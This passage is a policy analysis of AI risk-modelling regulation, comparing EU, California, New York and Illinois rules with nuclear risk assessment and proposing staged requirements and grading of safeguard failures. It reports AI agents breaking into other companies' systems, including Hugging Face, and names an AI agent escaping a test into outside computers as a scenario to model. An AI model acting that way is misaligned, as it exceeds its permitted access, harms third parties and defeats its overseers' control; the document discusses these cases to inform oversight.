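The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test an AI model, require safeguards, and have the model restricted or withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the first choice and these powers as a fallback. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a proposal to delay other parts of the Act does not directly affect these powers.

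The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of AI models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents in which their AI agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that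 month. These questions resemble the NRC's usual information demands, which follow a suspected problem, more than its 1988 request for a study of every plant.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from the "development" of an AI model, which supports including them, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the narrower reading prevails, a developer could leave accidents during development out of its analysis, much as the early plant studies left out accidents during shutdown.

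### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) deals with that gap more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier AI models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework and transparency reports, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk, in outline, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That definition sets a minimum size for the harm but doesn't require a probability.

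Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group was campaigning against using the law as a national model, but its objection is reasonable. An official who sees only a published summary is unlikely to spot a bad assumption in the underlying work.

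New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

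The most important difference for risk modelling is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can make rules. It might use this power to specify what a risk assessment must contain, which California's officials cannot easily do. Nobody has yet tested how far the office's power extends.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also update their frameworks every year, and the law regulates auditors' access and the publication of audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

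The audit checks compliance. Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each release, the developer will run a hacking test and have experts estimate the chance of a serious cyberattack. An auditor can confirm that the developer did both, but the developer could pass even if the experts' estimate was ten times too low. If the developer skipped the test, the auditor would report the omission, but the audit would not show how much risk it had added.

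Illinois also sets a lower standard for developers' disclosures than the EU sets for their methods. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that SB 315 does not require disclosures to match or exceed industry best practice, though it encourages them to. Federal rules could eventually replace some of the state's requirements, because Illinois has a process for accepting compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

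The table compares the four regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a risk model required? | The Code requires modelling of pathways to harm; the Act requires only an assessment | No; a framework and risk assessments | No; same as California | No; a framework and risk assessments |
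| Must developers estimate likelihood? | Yes under the Code, but words are enough | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Who receives the result? | The AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary | The public gets summaries; the Office of Emergency Services gets those on internal use | The public gets summaries | The public gets summaries |
| Who checks it? | The AI Office; outside evaluators normally test the AI model | The attorney general enforces the law; no routine audit | A new state office oversees compliance | An independent auditor checks compliance each year from 2028 |
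| Must developers update it? | After material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable AI models | Yearly review of the framework; new reports for new AI models | Same as California | Yearly update of the framework; new reports for new or substantially changed AI models |
| Can the regulator demand more? | Yes, including documents and access to the AI model | The state can seek penalties for violations | The office can make rules | A state agency can recommend changes to the law |

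A company that operates in both Europe and California can meet many of these duties with one document. METR (2025), which independently evaluates AI systems, wrote a sample framework that combines the Code with SB 53 and marks the source of each part. The framework marks its example methods for analysing and reducing risk as coming from neither text.

### What developers do in practice

Before enforcement began, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' published practices with Measure 3.3. It found that Anthropic modelled threats in three stages. The company first mapped who might cause a catastrophe, how, and what harm would follow, to judge whether an AI model was approaching one of its capability thresholds. It then mapped how someone could misuse the released system, and finally considered security. For some other companies, the institute found no public safety framework.

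Anthropic's 2026 risk reports offer a better test of such work, because METR has reviewed them using more than the published text. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that month, draws on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

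The criticised assumption affects how long a risk assessment remains useful. If AI abilities improve twice as fast, six months brings as much progress as a year did before. A developer that misjudges the pace could follow the Code's six-month schedule and still leave an outdated estimate in place.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's criticism changed the company's mind.

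METR's access made this a more thorough check than the NRC's routine review of what licensees had submitted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it was deciding what the public could see of a review of its own work. The public has to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

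The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from another developer, approaches the subject differently. The developer's virus-planning trial measured how much an AI system helped at one stage of one path to harm, while METR measured how fast a company's AI models were improving. Both results could go into an AI risk model, but neither is an estimate of harm, and a regulator couldn't use them to decide which company posed the greater risk.

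### What the nuclear system has and AI regulation lacks

The most basic thing missing is a common method. The NRC didn't have one in 1988 either, and the first PRA standard came 14 years later. European law already allows for a similar standard for AI. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers can rely on a code of practice until a European harmonised standard is published, and a developer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. The standard could specify what an AI risk model must include while leaving the choice of technique to the developer, as the ASME/ANS standard does.

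Developers' results are also hard to compare. Two companies could both report a "moderate" cyber risk even if one meant a 1% chance of €1 billion in damage and the other a 10% chance of €10 billion. The expected losses would be €10 million and €1 billion. Even if both companies reported percentages, one might give the risk for a year and the other for the whole time an AI model is on sale. Nuclear licensees defined core damage in different ways, but they at least expressed its frequency per reactor-year.

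Regulators also do not get a working AI risk model that they can change and run again. The AI Office comes closest, because developers must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the AI model's abilities as fully as possible. In the previous section's invented example, 200 attempts at misuse a year led to 0.04 harmful events with the safeguard working and would lead to two without it. To work out that a partly broken safeguard, which let through 20% of attempts, would raise the rate to 0.4, an official would need the separate steps of the calculation as well as those two figures. The AI Office could ask for the steps, but a developer that had estimated the risk only as "moderate" would have none to hand over.

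None of the four regimes requires the regulator to build its own model, as the NRC did with its SPAR models. The AI Office has the best starting material because it receives reports from many developers, but it may not have enough people. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. In November 2026, according to Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties still depended on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A regulator would have to trust these inputs before it could run its own risk model.

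## Whether to require AI risk models, and how a staged requirement could work

Regulators have good reason to require AI risk models now, provided they don't yet base important decisions on the numbers. The nuclear studies were worth doing even while their total risk estimates were unreliable. Most objections to an AI requirement concern particular uses of the results, such as approving a release or relaxing a rule, and a regulator could postpone those uses.

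### The case for a requirement

To build a risk model, people have to trace how a system could fail, and that work can be useful before anyone trusts the model's totals. The analysts at Kewaunee didn't need an accurate core damage frequency to see that floodwater could burst through a door. An AI developer might discover that two safeguards it had counted as independent rely on the same filter, so one trick gets past both. It could fix this without knowing how many attackers would have tried the trick.

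There is less evidence that risk models would help AI developers find things to improve. Nearly every nuclear licensee found something, but each was studying its own plant, with access to its drawings and crew. The SaferAI team's nine cyberattack models describe attacks in general and contain no safeguards, so they couldn't have exposed a faulty one. Only developers can examine their systems as closely as the licensees examined their plants. That is a reason to require them to do it, but it also means that nobody outside the companies can say how much they would find.

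Common methods also tend to emerge only after people have started modelling. The first PRA standard appeared 14 years after the NRC's 1988 letter, and by then the industry had 75 submissions that showed where analysts disagreed. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper reports no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. A regulator that waited for consensus could wait a long time, because many of the disagreements a standard has to settle appear only when several teams model the same thing. But the NRC could have avoided some of its trouble by settling a few definitions at the start, such as when a core counts as damaged.

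Ratings based on estimated risk also require information about what is being rated. The NRC's first ratings relied heavily on plant information from the Individual Plant Examinations. An AI regulator could start with its own simplified models, as the NRC did when it studied near-accidents, but it would still need to know which safeguards each developer uses and what those safeguards depend on. Developers may not document this thoroughly unless required to, because they would pay for the work while much of the benefit would go to possible victims outside the company.

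### Who would build, check and judge the models

Touzet and colleagues sketch one way to divide the work. A regulator would require developers to model the paths to harm and to express the results as a probability and an amount of harm, in units such as money lost or lives affected. Independent experts would audit the models. The regulator would then compare the results with limits on tolerable risk that it had set beforehand, and decide whether to allow the system's release. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of institutions and limits to policymakers.

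This proposal requires better risk estimates than NRC-style ratings do. A release limit applies to the total risk, so an omitted path to harm can make a dangerous system look acceptable. A rating depends on how much one fault changes the risk. An analyst calculates that change by subtracting one estimate from another, which cancels out some errors. A regulator could therefore have models good enough to rate some faults years before it had models good enough to license a release.

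Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should produce at least the baseline models. Outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend them using independent information. The participants suggested learning from insurers, product-testing laboratories and standards bodies. They also wanted teams to combine specialists in a particular danger, such as biological weapons, with people who understand how AI changes an attacker's work.

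Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate job from estimating it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken this decision over from democratic institutions. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

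Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find the same division of labour in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that their products are safe enough. Khlaaf and West, who write mainly about military AI, harshly criticise the AI safety field but don't reject risk analysis. They want governments to hold AI to the kind of limits that nuclear-era institutions established. A requirement that developers estimate risks and public bodies judge them would address part of their complaint.

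### Whether the numbers would mislead

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the trained forecasters put it at 0.38% or less, even after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

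Track records can't settle such a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But her 1% floor changes only about one forecast in 100, and the usual scoring rules barely penalise it. They calculate that, under a common logarithmic rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

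Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a single estimate of extinction risk that governments use to justify costly restrictions. It is weaker against a model of ransomware, because analysts have records for some of the steps. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. A search for faulty safeguards nearly meets that standard, because the repairs could also prevent ordinary fraud and data theft. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, which is easier with a model broken into steps than with one overall guess.

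The steps can still make a guess look more solid than it is. Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates, but they warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. In the earlier example of a broken safeguard, the added risk could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.3 harmful events. Reporting only the middle figure of 0.03 would hide that hundredfold range. For loss of control, where analysts have neither incident records nor an agreed list of steps, a regulator should ask for the paths and the safeguards but not for a probability.

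Companies could also use their risk estimates to get rules relaxed. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that this happened with nuclear plants. A developer with a low estimate might ask to drop a safeguard or skip a test. Khlaaf and West describe a related danger, in which AI companies borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older industries and weaken their meaning. The same could easily happen to "risk model".

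Regulators could address much of this with a one-way rule, under which an early risk model could justify adding a safeguard but not removing one. Jackson and colleagues give a reason to treat the two differently: an estimate that omits some paths to harm can guide repairs, but enforcing a risk limit may require an upper bound. However, the rule would weaken the incentive to keep models up to date. Nuclear licensees did so largely because their models earned them relief from other requirements. If AI developers can't earn such relief, the regulator will have to enforce upkeep by law.

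### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology that changes quickly, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Many of these objections concern proposals about weapons treaties or an international agency. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful where two technologies differ, since it can show which policies won't transfer.

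Some of the differences matter much less for a domestic modelling requirement. The difficulty of detecting software is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but a domestic regulator already knows who the developer is and is asking about a system the company admits to having. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept that weapons are a poor comparison and turn instead to civilian power plants, which share with AI the problem of a rare accident too large for the company to pay for. The breadth and speed of AI remain obstacles. A plant analyst starts from a fairly stable list of initiating events, but nobody has such a list for everything a general-purpose AI system might do. The regulator can limit the requirement to a few scenarios, but then has to remember how much it has left out.

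Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, which found that formal compliance procedures let nuclear regulators and companies overlook uncomfortable knowledge. A large risk model could have the same effect. Its owners might update thousands of numbers every year without asking basic safety questions, such as whether a nuclear plant's sea wall is high enough.

### Self-assessment, speed and secrecy

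Developers who build their own risk models are assessing themselves. They know their systems best, but they also have the most to lose from a high estimate. Participants in the workshop insisted that no organisation should both help a developer with its risk model and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. If a regulator picked the reviewer at random from an approved pool, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

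That would not create a pool of qualified people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats the independence of outside assessors as unsolved, because they can become dependent on the companies they assess and a few organisations can end up doing most of the assessments. The regulator could at least measure reviewers' performance by occasionally planting errors, as the SaferAI team did with its reviewer. The errors should include missing paths to harm as well as wrong numbers.

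The NRC gave licensees three years to do their studies, while some AI developers release new models only weeks apart. A developer that released one every six weeks would put out 26 in that time. But much of an AI risk model describes things that don't change with each release, such as who the attackers are, what they want and how their targets defend themselves. Building the first version takes longest. After that, analysts using the SaferAI method could often use new test scores to update the parts that do change.

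A narrow request could be much quicker, like the NRC's 1981 letter on pipe breaks, which set a 45-day deadline. But workshop participants worried that risk modelling and AI testing lacked the resources to keep up, and a shorter deadline would make that worse.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for the NRC's original studies, because a good model of a biological attack would also help an attacker. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different levels of detail. The public might learn which kinds of harm a developer had modelled and what it changed as a result, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios. Participants thought the structure of a model was often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. For the most dangerous scenarios, officials could read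 the files at the developer's premises, much as nuclear licensees kept the second tier of their documents available for audit.

Developers also have a legal reason not to record or report the risks they find. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that identifies an inexpensive fix in writing but doesn't make it may be creating evidence for a similar claim. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that report risks in good faith. That protection would have to lapse if the company then failed to act, because otherwise it would reward developers for finding faults and leaving them unfixed.

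### Whether something else should come first

One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with tests or other evidence. Behrens and Özcan note that British nuclear operators must submit safety cases, so the approach can support a mature system of regulation. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the company and doesn't require a probability for every step.

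Touzet and colleagues explain why a safety case can't replace a risk model. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support a conclusion, which is a different task from listing the ways it could be wrong. They also sometimes replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, a developer might argue that its AI system can't help with a cyberattack because the system failed a set of hacking puzzles. The paper cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that a persuasive case can hide failures nobody has examined and advises trying to show that the system is unsafe. A safety case alone also won't show how much risk a broken safeguard added. A regulator could ask for both, since a risk model can supply evidence for the safety case.

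The case for putting fixed rules first is stronger. American nuclear plants had to withstand a list of design-basis accidents long before the NRC asked them for risk studies. Touzet and colleagues found firm pass-or-fail requirements in all five industries they examined. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

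This is a good argument against approving AI systems based on a calculated risk, but a weaker one for delaying risk models. Regulators can already write firm rules about some things, such as protecting an AI model from theft or testing it before release. They can't yet write the equivalent of the engine rule, because an AI system's behaviour is too hard to predict and verify. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until that research succeeds, a risk model can help regulators choose which rules to write, while the existing rules stay in force regardless of the model's results.

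Capability thresholds are also quicker to apply, and many developers already use them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some developers stop development or withhold release when a system reaches a threshold, while others strengthen its safeguards. Developers often leave out a safety margin. Regulators could fix these inconsistencies without a risk model, and probably should. But an AI system has the same capabilities whether or not its safeguards work, so a capability threshold can't distinguish a trivial safeguard failure from a serious one.

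### A staged requirement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulation that grows in phases. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before training began. Rules on security, data centres and releases would tighten similarly, and governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. Belfield's phases increase the government's control over AI development, whereas the five stages in the table increase its reliance on risk models. The order of the stages and most of their entry tests are inferences from the NRC's experience.

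| Stage | Entry test | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information demand on a few scenarios | The regulator can compel answers and define the scenarios precisely | A few person-years at each developer | Generic answers that identify no weakness |
| 2. Reporting template and outside review | The first studies led to repairs that developers hadn't already planned | Time from scarce specialists | A backlog, or reviewers who depend on developers for work |
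| 3. Standard with update triggers | Separate teams studying one system rank its main weaknesses in much the same order | Permanent modelling teams | Immature methods that become hard to change |
| 4. Model held by the regulator | Officials can reproduce a developer's results and explain any large differences from their own | Permanent staff, secure computers and access to data | An outdated model, or one that copies developers' assumptions |
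| 5. Use in ratings | In a trial, separate teams give most past findings the same grade | Detailed assessments and appeals | Disputes over one assumption, or low grades for paths the model omits |

Risk models for different scenarios could move through the stages at different speeds. A model of ransomware might reach the last stage while a model of loss of control remained at the first.

**Information demand.** The regulator would send every frontier developer the same three or so scenarios and allow about four months for a response. The scenarios might be a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company, help with planning a biological attack, and an AI agent breaking out of a test into outside computers. For each one, the developer would trace the steps, list the safeguards at each step, say what those safeguards depend on, and report what it intended to fix. It could give probabilities as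 ranges or leave them out. In Europe, the AI Office's existing powers would probably be enough to require this.

The regulator should word its request to ask for improvements, because only 19 of the NRC's licensees declared a vulnerability but nearly all identified improvements. The cost would be modest for a large company. In 1988, the NRC estimated that each response would take about four person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that would be $2 million, or 0.2% of a training run costing $1 billion. Belfield expected in 2024 that the largest runs would soon cost billions.

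The regulator should decide whether to go further based on whether the studies led developers to change anything. If no developer found a repair worth making, the best argument for the requirement would have failed, and the regulator should redesign the request or drop it. Developers might credit the studies with changes they had already planned, so they should give the regulator a sealed list of those changes before starting the studies.

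**Template and outside review.** A template would make answers comparable by fixing the period, the types of harm, and the baseline of attackers without useful AI. It could also require developers to state what kind of estimate each number is. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that would suit this. At level 0, an analyst only identifies the hazard. Level 1 gives a worst case, level 3 a single best estimate, and level 5 a set of curves that also shows how far the sources or experts disagree. A developer could then submit a worst case without presenting it as a forecast.

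The division of work between developers and outside reviewers comes from the workshop, and the warning about delay comes from the NRC's backlog of plant studies. If ten developers each modeled three scenarios, a regulator would have 30 models to review in each round. It could briefly review the structure of every model and choose a few at random for a full check, including the calculations, which the NRC's reviewers usually did not check.

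**Standard with update triggers.** A standard would specify what an AI risk model has to include and leave the technique to the developer, as the nuclear standard does. The test for entering this stage draws on the workshop, whose participants thought it more useful for models to agree on which safeguard helps most than on the total risk. The studies of Wolf Creek and Callaway disagreed about how dangerous the same room was, and a standard based on methods with such inconsistent results would give a false impression of quality.

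Most workshop participants favoured updating risk models when certain events occur. Those events need clear definitions, because developers will dispute what counts as a "much more capable" AI system. The standard should name a test score or another observable trigger, with a fixed deadline as a fallback. Belfield's proposal suggests adding the start of a very large training run as a trigger. An assessment at that point has to rely on predictions of the system's abilities, but it comes before the developer's own staff begin using the system.

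**Model held by the regulator.** Officials need their own risk model so they can switch off a safeguard and see how the estimated risk changes. This stage follows the example of the NRC's SPAR models, most of which came within a factor of two of the licensee's estimate. AI risk models may not agree that closely for a long time, so at first officials could look for estimates within a factor of ten of each other and agreement on which safeguards matter most. Keeping the models up to date would be the larger problem, since the NRC fell behind with its SPAR models even though power plants change slowly.

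**Use in ratings.** The NRC tried its new oversight process at 13 reactors before applying it everywhere. An AI regulator could have two teams separately grade the same past findings, without any consequences for the developers. The wider the grades, the less closely the teams' estimates have to agree. Suppose one team's estimates are always three times the other's, and the results are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The teams will give different grades to about 48% of findings if each grade covers a factor of ten, as the NRC's white and yellow grades do, and to about 24% if each covers a factor of 100. An AI regulator should therefore start with wide grades, although two findings in the same grade could then differ greatly in seriousness.

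### One model for each developer or a shared one

A separate model for each developer is better for finding faults, because safeguards differ between companies, but it is a wasteful way to study attackers, who are largely the same people for every company. The SaferAI team had nine experts each make about 50 estimates twice for a single scenario, which came to roughly 900 judgments. If ten developers each repeated that for three scenarios, they would need 27,000 judgments, many of them from the same small group of specialists, while one shared exercise would need 2,700.

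A shared model can also show how one company's safeguards affect risk at another. Suppose two developers each face 200 serious attempts at misuse a year. The first developer's safeguards let through 2% of them and the second's let through 5%, and 1% of the attempts that get through cause serious harm. The expected number of harmful events a year is then 0.04 at the first developer and 0.1 at the second. If the first developer starts blocking every attempt, its own model shows a fall of 0.04. But if all its attackers move to the second developer, the total rises from 0.14 to 0.2. Some attackers would give up or use a freely downloadable AI model instead, and only a risk model of the whole sector could include those choices.

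If companies share one model, a mistake in it affects all of them. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus in favour of several models, because disagreements between them show which assumptions matter. Participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independently built models and presents an overall view. They noted that governments have put political pressure on the panel, and that an AI equivalent would face commercial pressure too.

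The best arrangement is probably a shared model of attackers, targets and harm, joined to each developer's own model of its AI system and safeguards. The regulator would commission at least one alternative to the shared model from a separate team. A shared model would be easiest to build for cyberattacks, because the ATT&CK catalogue already provides a common set of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so a shared model of those risks would first need an agreed vocabulary.

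### Rating findings in the meantime

Regulators will have findings to grade for years before any AI risk model is good enough to use for grading them. The NRC already grades some problems without a core damage calculation. For example, it usually rates emergency planning failures by the function the plant has lost. An AI regulator could similarly grade a finding by counting the protections that remained. The scheme below does this for safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

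| Interim grade | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No safeguard became less effective | The developer corrects the problem |
| Moderate | A safeguard failed or weakened, but at least two independent ones still worked | The next audit checks the correction |
| Serious | Only one independent safeguard still worked | Outside experts review the cause and the repair |
| Severe | No other tested safeguard still worked | The developer restricts access until it has made the repair |

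The earlier fault, which let through 20% of misuse attempts instead of 2%, would be serious if one other safeguard still worked and severe if none did. A fault that lasted more than 30 days could move up one grade of severity. Deliberately false or incomplete reports should be graded on a separate scale, as they are at the NRC.

Counting safeguards is crude because it treats a strong filter and a weak one alike, and because two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same attack. Developers would therefore have to test whether one safeguard stops the attacks that get past another before counting the two as independent. Auditors should also record how long each fault lasted, how many more attempts it let through and which other safeguards were working. Analysts could later put those figures into a risk model and compare its grades with the interim grades. This would give the regulator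 real cases for the trial.
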